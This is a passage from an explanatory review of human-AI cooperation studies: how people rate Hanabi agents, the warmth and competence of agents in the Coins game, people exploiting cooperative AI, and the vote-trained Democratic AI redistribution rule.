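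The 241 participants each played four games with one agent and four with another, again without knowing which agent they had. The first game with each agent was for practice. Participants received $5 plus a dollar for each point of their average score. After each set of games, they rated their agreement with statements about the agent. The researchers added up the answers to six of these statements, which covered teamwork, trust, predictability, mutual understanding and how well the team would do in future, to get a teamwork rating with a range of about 35 points.

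The off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, so people don't necessarily prefer hand-written rules. Other-Play and Any-Play were rated poorly, although they had the best average scores with other kinds of agents, at 16.4 and 16.1. The off-belief agents averaged only 12.5 to 14.8 with other kinds of agents, but they scored higher than Other-Play and Any-Play with people. Someone who chose a partner for people by its scores with other agents would therefore have picked one that scored lower with people and was liked less.

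The table shows each measure's correlation with the teamwork rating, excluding RandomBot. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measure from games between agents | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Link between a player's move and the partner's next move | 0.33 (curved relationship) |
| Variety of moves | 0.30 |
| Score with separately trained agents of the same kind | 0.23 (learned agents only) |
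| Variety of responses to the partner's moves | 0.23 |
| Using moves in the same way regardless of the situation | −0.22 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.20 |
| Score with copies of itself | 0.17 |
| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.17 |
| Playing a card known to be unplayable | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Score with other kinds of agents | 0.05 (not significant) |

The researchers measured variety by entropy,

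$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the share of an agent's moves that are of type $x$. There are 20 types: playing or discarding any of five cards, and hinting any of five colours or five numbers. An agent that discarded on every turn would have an entropy of zero. But RandomBot had the most varied moves of all the agents and the worst ratings, so rewarding variety for its own sake would be a mistake.

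The link between successive moves is how much information one player's move gives about the other's next move. People rated agents highest when this value was intermediate. An agent with a value near zero hardly responds to its partner, while one with a very high value may depend on signals that people can't follow.

Even the score that people achieved with an agent correlated only 0.20 with their rating of it. Siu and colleagues highlight the surprising result that an agent's score with other agents can predict its rating better than its score with people does. This result depends on which agents are included. It holds for the 0.23 in the table, which excludes SmartBot and HolmesBot, but once RandomBot was removed, an agent's score with copies of itself predicted its rating slightly less well than its score with people did.

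A more serious problem is that all of these correlations rest on seven agents at most. The ratings come from 241 people, but each measure in the table has only one value per agent. Three of the seven agents come from off-belief learning, and people rated them highly. Any measure that happens to separate those three from the others will seem to predict the ratings, whether or not people care about it. The measures also overlap so much that the researchers couldn't estimate their separate effects. The result that agents' scores with other kinds of agents didn't predict the ratings is easier to interpret, because Other-Play and Any-Play are direct counterexamples.

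### Why moves that look irrational are costly

Participants could also press a button at any time to mark a partner's last move as questionable. The researchers gave them no examples of questionable moves, and then checked the marked moves against two kinds of apparent mistake. One is discarding a card that the hints have already shown to be playable, when playing it would score a point at once. The other is playing a card that the hints have shown to be unplayable, which loses a life and scores nothing. Game theorists call a move dominated if another available move gives a better result whatever the other player does. The researchers applied this definition only to the result of the current turn.

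In games between agents, each of these mistakes made up about 1% of moves or less, apart from RandomBot's discards. In games with people, 43% of the clicks that followed an agent playing a card were for playing a known unplayable card, and 13% of the clicks that followed a discard were for discarding a known playable card. The clicks are better evidence than the correlations because the participants were reacting to particular moves.

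Siu and colleagues also calculate that a one-percentage-point rise in discards of playable cards goes with a 9-point drop in the teamwork rating. But only RandomBot made this mistake on more than about 0.5% of its turns, so the figure is extrapolated well beyond the data.

A single bad move can do this much damage because the players can't talk. If your partner throws away a card you have just identified as playable, you can't ask why. You may conclude that it misunderstood the hint or that it ignores hints, and either way you have less reason to use another hint token on it. Some participants in 2021 reacted in roughly this way when they stopped trying to work with Other-Play.

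Some of these moves may be good. Kantack's agent, which averaged 16.5 points with 21 people, learned to give up on cards it was unlikely to be able to play in time. Once the deck is down to 29 cards, it freely discards the 5 of any colour whose pile hasn't been started. Human players usually protect their 5s, because losing one lowers the highest possible score. But the agent was trying to raise the average score, and an unstarted pile may never reach 5. A partner who doesn't know this will think the agent is wasting an irreplaceable card.

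Siu and colleagues compare such moves with "move 37" in the Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake at first but proved decisive. A Go player doesn't need the opponent's trust, but a brilliant move in Hanabi may backfire if it makes the partner stop cooperating. They therefore recommend training agents to avoid moves that look irrational, or explaining the reasons for such moves to people beforehand.

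Some evidence suggests that explanations help. In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) used a language model to judge which moves fitted a plain-language instruction, and trained Hanabi agents to favour those moves while still trying to score. People coordinated significantly better with these agents when they knew the instruction. The agents' convention was the same either way, so the difference came from what people knew about it.

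### Learned and hand-written partners

Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, added a human partner to the comparison. Their main aim was to develop two questionnaires, which they tested in Hanabi with partners of clearly different quality. In the first, players rate how cooperative the partner seemed, for example whether it made clear what it wanted to achieve. In the second, they rate how much the two players felt like a team. Both use a scale from 1 to 6.

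The 94 participants, all students, played two games each with another person, with a rule-based agent called Piers and with a learned agent called Rainbow.

| Average rating | Human | Piers (rules) | Rainbow (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Feeling of being a team | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Own contribution (part of the team score) | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Participants rated Piers close to the human partner, with no significant difference on the team questionnaire, and rated Rainbow far below both. They rated their own contribution about equally whoever they played with, which inflated Rainbow's team score. On the questions about the partner's contribution alone, Rainbow scored 2.4 and Piers 3.9. Ratings of cooperativity followed ratings of the partner's competence more closely than ratings of its warmth.

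Before they filled in the questionnaires, participants learned whether their partner had been a person or an AI. That could have influenced the small gap between the human and Piers, but it can't easily explain the large gap between two artificial agents.

Rainbow had trained only with Piers, however, so Attig and colleagues expected it to do badly. The experiment therefore shows how people rate a learned agent with a known weakness, but provides little evidence about learned agents in general. The paper also doesn't report the game scores, so it's unclear how much of the low rating is due to Rainbow's style and how much to lost games.

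In 2025, people preferred the off-belief agents, which had learned without human data, to the hand-written programs, so the 2021 and 2026 results don't show that people simply dislike learned partners. Hand-written programs probably have an advantage because programmers can build in conventions that people already use, as they did in SmartBot and Piers. Off-belief learning seems to gain some of the same advantage by starting from the literal meaning of a hint. People probably care less about how an agent learned to play than about whether they can make sense of its moves.

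The size of SmartBot's lead over Other-Play is also uncertain. The 2025 paper describes their ratings as comparable in one passage, but in another it puts Other-Play markedly below most of the other agents. Most of the 2025 participants knew little about Hanabi, so a smaller lead would fit the earlier finding that novices rated the two alike.

The ratings in these three studies are all stated preferences. None of the studies let people choose a partner for another paid game, so it is unknown whether the participant who scored 70 points with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot would still have picked SmartBot if each point had been worth money.

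## Coins: judging an artificial partner's warmth and competence

*Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* describes three experiments by Kevin McKee, Xuechunzi Bai and Susan Fiske. In the largest, 301 people could leave a partner they disliked and play on alone. None of the Hanabi studies let people act on their dislike of a partner.

Players in Overcooked and Hanabi share a score, but in Coins each player can gain at the other's expense. A person therefore has to judge both whether the partner is acting in their interest and how well it plays.

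According to *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, 2006), people everywhere judge each other by warmth and competence. Warmth is about intent and covers traits such as friendliness, sincerity and trustworthiness, while competence is about ability and covers traits such as skill, intelligence and efficiency. In a game, warmth comes down to whether the other player's aims fit mine, and competence to whether they can achieve those aims. The two judgments depend on each other, because a skilled player is more useful as a friend and more dangerous as an enemy.

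In a common-payoff game, whatever helps one player helps the other, so the rules largely determine a partner's warmth. This may be why Attig and colleagues found that Hanabi players' ratings of a partner's cooperativeness followed its competence more closely than its warmth. In Coins, a partner's warmth and competence can both vary.

### The game and its four agents

Two players of different colours walk around a small room where coins of either colour appear at random. A player collects a coin by stepping on it and gets 1 point, whatever the coin's colour. If the coin is the other player's colour, that player loses 2 points.

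Suppose a red coin and a blue coin appear, and the red player takes both. Red gains 2 points and Blue loses 2. When the next pair appears, Blue takes both, and both players are back at zero. If they had each taken only their own coins, they would both have 2 points. Every coin that goes to its owner adds 1 point to their joint total, and every coin that goes to the other player subtracts 1. But a player earns a point by taking any coin, so there is always a temptation to take the other player's.

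McKee, Bai and Fiske wanted agents that differed in warmth and competence, so they varied two settings. The first is Social Value Orientation, a concept from psychology that describes how much a person cares about other people's results as an angle, $\theta$. In a two-player game, the agent's training reward is

$$U = r_{\text{self}}\cos\theta + r_{\text{other}}\sin\theta,$$

where $r_{\text{self}}$ is what the agent earns and $r_{\text{other}}$ is what the other player earns. At 0 degrees, the second term disappears and the agent learns only from its own points. At 90 degrees, it would learn only from the other player's. The researchers used 0 degrees for "selfish" agents and 45 degrees, where both players' points count equally, for "prosocial" ones.

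| Coin the agent takes | Agent's points | Other player's points | Training reward at 0° | Training reward at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own colour | +1 | 0 | +1 | +0.71 |
| The other player's colour | +1 | −2 | +1 | −0.71 |

The selfish agent gets the same reward for either kind of coin, while the prosocial agent's penalty for taking the other player's coin equals its reward for taking its own. All the agents trained in self-play for 50 million steps. The selfish ones quickly learned to collect coins but never to leave the other player's alone, so their joint score stayed around zero, as in the exchange between Red and Blue. The prosocial ones learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they mostly took their own, and their joint score was much higher.

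The second setting affects skill. After training, the researchers gave some agents a "trembling hand", which made them take a random action half the time instead of the one they had chosen. A trembling agent wanders and collects fewer coins. If it's prosocial, it also steps on the wrong coins more often.

Combining the two settings gave four agents: steady selfish, trembling selfish, steady prosocial and trembling prosocial. The researchers expected the angle to determine how warm an agent seemed and the trembling to determine how competent it seemed.

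### Three ways of asking

In the first study, 101 people played 12 one-minute rounds and earned 10 cents per point. They met each agent three times and could recognise it by its colour, which stayed the same. After each round, they rated the agent on five-point scales for how "warm", "well-intentioned", "competent" and "intelligent" it was. The researchers averaged the first two ratings into a warmth score and the other two into a competence score. After every second round, participants said which of their last two partners they preferred, and how strongly. By the end, they had compared every agent with every other.

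The next study, with 99 people, repeated this but added 2 points to every payoff. People react more strongly to losses than to equal gains, and the researchers wanted to check that the results didn't depend on players losing points. A player now got 3 points for collecting any coin, and the other player got 2 points if the coin was the collector's colour and nothing if it wasn't.

The new rules only partly preserve the dilemma. McKee, Bai and Fiske write that they preserve it because every payoff rises by the same amount, but the extra points come with each coin, and the number of coins collected can vary. Taking the other player's coins is still selfish, but it does less damage. Under the original rules, it lowers the joint total by 1. Under the new rules, it raises the total by 3, so it harms the pair only if the owner would otherwise have collected the coin, which would have added 5.

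The 301 people in the partner-choice study also played under these milder rules. Each met only one agent, since meeting several might have tired them or made their choice depend on the order. They played one round with the agent, rated it, and then learned that they would play one more round, either with the same partner or alone. If they played alone, they would have no rival for the coins, but they would give up the 2 points they received whenever the partner collected a coin of its own colour.

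Biologists and economists use such partner-choice designs to study cooperation in animals and people. McKee, Bai and Fiske also compare the choice to the decision to adopt a technology, as when a commuter tries a few rides in a self-driving car before deciding whether to switch.

### Warmth, competence and preference

The settings changed people's impressions much as expected. With the original payoffs, participants rated the prosocial agents 3.52 out of 5 for warmth on average and the selfish ones 1.75. They rated the steady agents 3.53 for competence and the trembling ones 3.00. The other two studies produced similar gaps.

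People also mostly agreed about which agents they preferred. They favoured both prosocial agents over both selfish ones, and the trembling selfish agent over the steady one. To find out what these preferences depended on, the researchers fitted separate statistical models. One used only the participant's score with each agent, another only which agent it was, and a third only the warmth and competence ratings.

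| | Original payoffs | Shifted payoffs | Play again or alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 101 | 99 | 301 |
| Odds ratio for warmth | 2.23 | 2.63 | 2.10 |
| Odds ratio for competence | 0.78 | 0.81 | no significant effect |
| Variation explained by score | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Variation explained by which agent it was | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Variation explained by warmth and competence | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

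The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and an 80% chance is odds of 4. An odds ratio is the number by which the odds are multiplied when something else goes up by one unit. If a participant in the partner-choice study rates an agent 2 for warmth and is equally likely to play with it again or alone, the odds of playing together are 1. Under the model, if they had rated it 3 for warmth and just as competent, the odds would be 1 × 2.10 = 2.10, or a 68% chance of playing together. At a warmth rating of 4, the odds would be 2.10 × 2.10 = 4.41, or about an 82% chance.

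In the other two studies, people marked their preference between two agents on a scale, which the model treats as a number from 0 to 1. With the original payoffs, the predicted preference for an agent rose from the midpoint, 0.5, to 0.69 if it seemed one point warmer than the other and equally competent. The preference fell to 0.44, slightly against the agent, if it seemed one point more competent and equally warm.

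A higher score with an agent also made people more likely to prefer it. The odds ratio for score was 1.12 per point with the original payoffs and 1.06 in the other two studies. These ratios are hard to compare with those for impressions because one point in the game is a much smaller step than one point on a five-point scale. The bottom half of the table gives a fairer comparison. Impressions explained more of the variation than scores did in all three studies, and more than twice as much in the two with shifted payoffs.

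People's impressions of an agent's warmth and competence explained their preferences better than which agent they had played with. Two people who played with the same agent could judge it differently, and these differences went along with different preferences.

People may still have cared about points. The screen showed the three most recent coin pickups but no running total, so participants knew their scores only roughly. Their impression of how greedy an agent had been may have been their best guide to how it had affected their score. The change in payoffs also made the score less informative. Under the original rules, a player loses 2 points whenever the partner takes one of their coins, while under the shifted rules they only miss the chance to collect it. Part of the drop from 0.36 to 0.21 may come from this change.

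It's also hard to tell whether people's impressions of an agent shaped their preferences or the reverse. Someone who dislikes an agent for any reason may rate it as less warm. In all three studies, participants rated the agent just before they stated a preference or chose, and someone who has just rated a partner as cold may want to be consistent. A group that chose without rating anything first would have shown how much the ratings affected the choice. But the researchers controlled which agents people met, so we can tell that training an agent to give weight to the other player's points made people prefer it.

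### Why a clumsy partner might be preferable

McKee, Bai and Fiske had predicted that people would prefer competent partners, but they found a small effect in the opposite direction in both studies that compared agents directly.

The obvious explanation is that a less competent selfish agent does less harm to the person's score, because an agent that moves at random half of the time takes fewer coins, including fewer of the person's. If this were the whole explanation, perceived competence should stop mattering in a model that also includes the score. The researchers fitted such a model for each study and put all three measures on the same scale, so each odds ratio below is for a change of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation.

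| | Original payoffs | Shifted payoffs | Play again or alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 3.02 | 5.56 | 2.27 |
| Score | 2.13 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| Competence | 0.85 | 0.80 | no significant effect |

Competence still counted against an agent in the first two studies, though the evidence became weaker with the original payoffs (p = .012, compared with p < .001 before). So the participant's score doesn't explain the whole effect. But the score is an imperfect measure of how much the agent took, since it also depends on luck and on how well the participant played. It's an even worse measure under the shifted payoffs, where the effect of competence was slightly stronger, although the difference between the two studies is well within the margin of error. A more direct test would include the number of coins the agent took from the participant in the model.

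Another possible reason people held competence against a partner is that they took "competent" partly to mean "good at taking my coins". They rated the selfish agents as more competent than the prosocial ones (3.42 to 3.10 with the original payoffs). A player who grabs every coin looks good at a game about collecting them. McKee, Bai and Fiske wonder whether their tutorial or instructions made Coins seem more competitive than they intended.

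The partner-choice study does not support the idea that people like incompetence in general. Perceived competence had no detectable effect on whether participants chose to play again (p = .88, or p = .44 with the score included), though the study could have missed a small effect because each person made only one yes-or-no choice. But when participants in this study and the shifted-payoff study described their partners in their own words, they were slightly more positive about agents they considered competent.

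People react quite differently to AI systems they have only read about. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe and colleagues asked people how interested they were in trying systems with various descriptions.

| Description of the system | Average interest |
|---|---|
| Competent and warm | 3.35 |
| Competent but not warm | 2.55 |
| Warm but not competent | 1.63 |
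| Neither | 1.38 |

Here competence helped more than warmth did. People presumably expected these systems to use their skill on the user's behalf, whereas a selfish Coins agent uses its skill against the person. The value of competence may therefore depend on whose side the partner is on. The Coins results can't confirm this, because the models described here estimate a single effect of competence across all four agents. If this is right, people should prefer the steady agent to the trembling one when both are prosocial, and the trembling one when both are selfish. The researchers report a clear preference for the trembling agent in the selfish pair, but don't mention whether people preferred either agent in the prosocial pair.

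The choice of agents also limits the comparison between warmth and competence. Changing the angle moved the average warmth rating by almost 1.8 points, while trembling moved the average competence rating by only about half a point. Competence might have mattered much more if the agents had all been moderately generous but had ranged from expert to hopeless. When people met the same agent again, their competence ratings were also less consistent than their warmth ratings, which makes any effect of competence harder to detect. McKee, Bai and Fiske suggest trying more settings and other games.

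The experiments also didn't include an agent that cooperates with people who leave its coins alone and retaliates against people who take them. Without one, it's hard to tell how much people liked the prosocial agents for being considerate and how much for being easy to exploit. One participant wrote that an agent's caution "worked for me but made them seem easy to pick on".

### Guilt, and people who exploit machines

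That participant added that they wouldn't pick on the agent themselves. Others did take advantage of prosocial agents, and some regretted it. One wrote that the red player had been too nice: "It made me feel bad so I tried not to take many points". Another admitted to stealing coins "because it was easy" and feeling "kind of bad" about it. The selfish agents made people angry. One participant wanted to download the program's code and erase the character, and complained that both could have benefited if each had collected their own colour.

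The guilt is surprising because *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) found that people readily exploit a cooperative machine. The paper reports nine experiments with simple games for money, most of which take only one decision. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first. When the first player was another person, 75% of second players chose the equal split, compared with 34% when the first player was an AI.

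Low expectations of machines don't seem to explain why participants were less generous to AI agents than to humans. Karpus and colleagues had considered this explanation likely, but 83% of the second players expected an AI to trust them, compared with 79% for a human. The AI agents also chose cooperation as often as humans had in the same position.

| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
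|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% (not a significant difference) |
| Reciprocity (final decision) | 43% | 22% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, a player who expects the other to cooperate earns more by refusing to. In the Stag Hunt, refusing earns that player less, but still more than the other player gets. If people had mainly wanted to beat the machine, they would have refused in the Stag Hunt too. Most cooperated, which suggests that they cared more about the money.

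Karpus and colleagues designed the game Reciprocity so that the other player has to take a risk purely out of kindness. The participant then decides whether to return the favour or keep everything. People who kept everything felt significantly less guilty if the other player was an AI.

In further experiments, the researchers told some participants that the AI was earning money for an institution. People still exploited it in the Trust game, so the effect doesn't depend on believing that nobody loses anything. The result for Chicken was less clear in these experiments, which took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when participants seemed more cautious and cooperative in general.

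The participants' guilt is easier to reconcile with this work than McKee, Bai and Fiske suggest when they describe the two as conflicting. People can feel some guilt towards a machine and still treat it worse than they would treat a person. Coins had no human partners, so it can't show whether people would have taken fewer coins from a person or felt worse about it. The evidence of guilt is a few quoted comments from the first study, in which participants wrote more than 300 descriptions of agents, and at least one of the people who felt bad had taken the coins anyway.

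Coins and the Trust game may also produce different feelings. A Coins player spends a minute watching a partner walk past coins it could have taken, and meets it again in later rounds. In the Trust game, the AI's kindness is a single choice shown on a screen. It seems plausible that people feel worse about exploiting a partner whose restraint is longer and more visible, but nobody has tested this by giving both games to the same people.

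How people treat an AI partner also depends on their culture. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of the earlier American participants. In Japan, 56% of second players in the Trust game returned an AI's trust and 66% returned a human's. Facing an AI instead of a human multiplied the odds of cooperating by 0.65 in Japan, a difference that could be due to chance, and by 0.17 in the United States, a drop too large to attribute to chance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Japanese participants cooperated about as often with humans (41%) as with AI agents (42%).

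Japanese participants who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, while Americans rated theirs at 0.7. This difference between countries can't explain the guilt in Coins, because all the Coins participants lived in the United States.

These findings suggest that making an agent considerate is a good way to get people to choose it as a partner, but that some of them may then take advantage of it. Karpus and colleagues warn that people could become more inclined to exploit AI systems if companies and lawmakers advertise them as reliably benevolent.

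### Do people judge other AI systems in the same way?

McKee, Bai and Fiske also studied impressions of AI outside Coins. *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (2023) reports nine studies with 3,300 participants. In an initial study, 30 people attributed more intention to a virtual assistant, a recommender system and a game-playing program than to ordinary tools with similar uses. In a second study, also of 30 people, participants reported no more gratitude towards the AI systems than towards the tools, but said they were more likely to be polite to the AI systems.

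The researchers then asked 99 people to write a few sentences about systems such as Siri, AlphaGo and Netflix's film recommendations, and used a dictionary program to count words related to warmth and competence. About 9% of the content concerned warmth and 11% competence. The proportions were similar when another 113 people wrote about AI in hiring, health care, education and facial recognition. Participants chose their own words, so these dimensions aren't just a product of asking people to rate AI on them.

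Further studies in the series found that people saw a system as warmer when its interests matched those of humans, and as more competent when it worked independently of human direction. The first result helps explain why the angle had such a large effect in Coins, because at 45 degrees the agent learns partly to increase the person's points. In the last study, participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma with agents trained by reinforcement learning, and their ratings of the agents' warmth and competence again predicted how willing they were to cooperate.

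Later studies examined other kinds of AI. *Social perception in Human-AI teams*, by Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues, found that perceived warmth and competence both predict how receptive people are to an AI teammate. *The silicon service spectrum* reports that people judge chatbots mainly on these two dimensions, and that moderately competent chatbots seem warmest. *Humans Perceive Warmth and Competence in Large Language Models*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), found that people considered language models about as warm as other humans and more competent. The selfish Coins agents, rated below 2 out of 5 for warmth, therefore seemed much colder than the AI systems many people now talk to.

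One of these studies, *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleśkiewicz, 2026), tests the role of warmth more directly, though none of them repeats the Coins experiment. It varied how warm and how competent a partner appeared instead of relying on participants' own impressions. A representative sample of 400 US residents played a trust game with human and AI partners. They trusted the AI partners less overall, and the gap was especially large when the partners appeared low in warmth, so seeming cold may reduce trust in an AI more than trust in a person.

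## Democratic AI: a redistribution rule trained to win votes

The referee in the public goods game decides how much of the common fund each player gets back and takes no coins for itself. People judge it by voting, whereas they judged the agents in Coins by which coins they took. Koster and colleagues called their method Democratic AI because they trained the referee to maximize the votes it could expect. They wanted to know whether a network could learn a more popular way to divide the fund than the rules political philosophers have defended.

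The division is contentious because players start with different amounts. One of the four, the head player, is chosen at random and receives 10 coins in every round. The other three, the tail players, each receive the same amount, which can be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins, so all four players start equal only when that amount is 10. These amounts stay fixed for the whole session.

### Three ways to divide the fund

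The strict egalitarian rule splits the money equally, which encourages free riding. The libertarian rule returns 1.6 coins to players for each coin they gave, which widens the gap between rich and poor. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their endowment that they gave. It assumes that people are responsible for their choices but not for the advantages they start with.

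Let $c_i$ be what player $i$ gives and $e_i$ their endowment. $C$ is the total that all four give, and $P$ is the sum of the four fractions $c_i/e_i$. The payouts are then

$$y_i^{\text{strict}} = \frac{1.6\,C}{4}, \qquad y_i^{\text{libertarian}} = 1.6\,c_i, \qquad y_i^{\text{liberal}} = 1.6\,C\,\frac{c_i/e_i}{P}.$$

Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4. The head gives 5 coins and each tail gives all 4, so the total is 17 and the fund grows to 27.2. An equal split gives everyone 6.8 coins, and the libertarian rule gives the head 8. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, shares depend on the fraction of the endowment each player gave, which is 0.5 for the head and 1 for each tail. The head therefore gets 0.5/3.5, or one seventh of the fund, which is about 3.9 coins, and each tail gets two sevenths.

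| Rule | Payout to head | Payout to each tail | Head ends with | Head's result after giving nothing | Payout to each tail in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 14.8 | 4.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 10.0 | 6.4 |

Under the libertarian rule, the head gains 3 coins by giving 5. Under the other two rules, the head would end up with more coins by keeping everything. If the head realizes this and stops contributing, each tail loses 2 coins under the strict egalitarian rule and about 1.4 under the liberal egalitarian one.

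Giving more than 5 coins doesn't keep the head player from losing coins under the liberal egalitarian rule. If all four players give everything, each gets 8.8 coins, which is less than the 10 the head player started with.

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head gains from full cooperation when the tails have 8 or 6 coins each, but loses when they have 4 or 2, compared with the 10 coins it can always keep by giving nothing. When everyone gives everything, the rule pays each player 1.6 times the average endowment. That comes to 13.6 coins if the tails have 8 each, 11.2 if they have 6, 8.8 if they have 4 and 6.4 if they have 2.

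Real players behaved much as expected from this arithmetic. In a first experiment with 756 people, Koster and colleagues gave the tails 2, 4 or 10 coins. Contributions fell over ten rounds under the equal split and rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the tails quickly learned to give more. With unequal endowments, the heads' contributions stayed flat, and heads gave less when the tails were poorer. The order of the rules wasn't balanced in this experiment, but it was in the main one, where the researchers saw nearly the same pattern.

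To search the many rules that lie between these three, the researchers defined a family of rules with two parameters. The first, $w$, sets how much a player's payout depends on their own contribution rather than on the average contribution of the others. The second, $v$, sets whether contributions count in coins or as fractions of the endowment. The libertarian rule has $w = 1$ and $v = 0$, the liberal egalitarian rule has $w = 1$ and $v = 1$, and $w = 1/4$ gives the equal split.

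They then had their virtual players vote between rules from this family. The liberal egalitarian rule beat every other rule, sometimes narrowly. According to the preprint by Koster and colleagues, it won 53.3% of the simulated votes against the libertarian rule and 50.6% against a half-and-half blend of the two. Because it was the toughest opponent available, the researchers trained the network against it.

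### How votes became the reward

The researchers train the referee network in a loop of four steps, which they call acquire, model, optimise and repeat. They collect human games, fit virtual players to them, train the referee on the virtual players, and test the result with new people. They then use the new games to improve the virtual players for the next round. About 4,000 people took part in the pilot games, some of which used earlier versions of the referee.

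The virtual players supply contributions, but the network also needs votes. In the pilot games, people's votes depended most on their relative payout, which is the payout divided by the endowment. Koster and colleagues therefore added up each virtual player's relative payouts over ten rounds, giving $R_A$ under referee A and $R_B$ under referee B. They set the chance of a vote for A at

$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.4\,(R_A - R_B)}}.$$

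If the two sums are equal, the chance is 50%. If A's sum is higher by 1, the chance is about 80%. A difference of 1 means 4 more coins over the whole game for a tail player with 4 coins per round, and 10 more for the head player. An extra coin is therefore more likely to win a poor player's vote than a rich player's.

The formula doesn't account for fairness, what the other players get, or the coins a player keeps. A head player who keeps all 10 coins therefore has a relative payout of 0 for that round, while one who gives all 10 and gets 8.8 back has a relative payout of 0.88, despite ending up with fewer coins. The researchers reported that a wide range of values for the 1.4 in the formula produced similar rules, but that doesn't test the choice to base votes on payouts.

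Each training update used 512 simulated games played under the network's redistribution rule and another 512 played under the liberal egalitarian rule. The researchers paired these games, with four simulated votes per pair, for a total of 2,048 votes. The reward, $J$, was the expected number of votes for the network in each pair, averaged over the pairs.

Changing the rule can win votes in two ways. It can give a player a larger share of the existing fund, which raises that player's payout at once. Every step from shares to payouts to voting probabilities is a smooth formula, so calculus shows directly which small changes would help. The rule can also change what players contribute in later rounds. Here calculus alone fails, because contributions come in whole coins and the virtual players choose them partly at random. The researchers combined the two effects in one expression, whose slope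 tells the network how to change:

$$S = J + \bot(J)\sum_{i}\sum_{t=2}^{10}\log p(c_i^t).$$

The symbol $\bot$ means the calculation treats $J$ in the second term as a fixed number. The first term covers the direct effect on payouts. The second pushes the rule towards payouts that raise the probability of contributions that occurred in games ending with many votes. The virtual players don't change, so the network can influence them only through what it pays them. The sum starts at round 2 because players make their first contribution before seeing any payout.

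The researchers called the resulting rule the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism, or HCRM. They trained it against one carefully chosen rival. A later method, HCMD-zero, removed the need for such a rival.

### A lottery rather than a majority

A referee's share of the four votes set its chance of running the final rounds, which is equivalent to drawing one of the four ballots at random, although Tacchetti and colleagues describe the vote as "a simple majority rule". If three players voted for A and one for B, A would win under majority rule, but under this procedure B still had a 25% chance.

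With two options, neither the lottery nor a majority vote gives players a reason to vote strategically. The lottery's advantage is that every ballot always matters. Under majority rule, a head player who expects three tail players to vote the other way has little reason to think carefully about the choice.

The final comparison is majoritarian in another sense. The researchers pooled the votes from all groups and called a rule more popular if it got more than half. The training reward is closer to the lottery, because a fourth vote counts as much as a third. A network rewarded only for winning a majority could ignore the head player's vote. HCRM had some reason to seek that vote, though the tail players had three times as many votes between them.

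Even if people vote honestly in the final test, they may not have behaved honestly in the games that supplied the training data. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people who know their games will train an AI rule designer may play to influence the rule it produces. This probably didn't matter when strangers were playing for a few pounds, but it would matter if the rule were a tax.

### How people voted

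In the journal version, Koster and colleagues report that HCRM beat all three standard rules, with 66.2% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. Four players who have just shared a game are likely to vote alike, so the researchers used a statistical test that kept each group's votes together. All three results remained significant (p < .001). HCRM also beat human referees in a separate experiment.

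The supplement to the preprint by Koster and colleagues breaks these votes down by endowment. The table shows HCRM's share, rounded to whole percentages.

| Endowments (head, then tails) | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 57% | 62% | 44% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70% | 67% | 52% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 63% | 58% | 58% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 69% | 58% | 51% |
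| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 71% | 60% | 65% |

HCRM's weak spot is the top right cell of the table, where the tails had 2 coins and it got only 43.5% of 372 votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. If those votes were independent, a result this far from half would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. They aren't fully independent, and this is one of fifteen cells, so the evidence is only moderate. The journal article combines the top two rows, gives HCRM's share as 47.4% "under the most unequal conditions", and concludes that the two rules were about equally good there. But its one-tailed test (p = .897) couldn't have detected a defeat, because it checked only whether HCRM got more than half the votes.

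It's not clear why HCRM did badly there. A tail player with 2 coins can give only 0, 1 or 2, so finely graded incentives have little room to change the contribution. The head player holds 10 of the group's 16 coins and loses more from full cooperation than in any other condition.

The bottom row shows how much these percentages can vary by chance. When all endowments are equal, players who give the same number of coins also give the same fraction, so the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are identical. The 60% and 65% are therefore two measurements of the same contest. Combined, they put HCRM at about 63%, a clear win. A five-point gap between two cells, however, may be due to chance.

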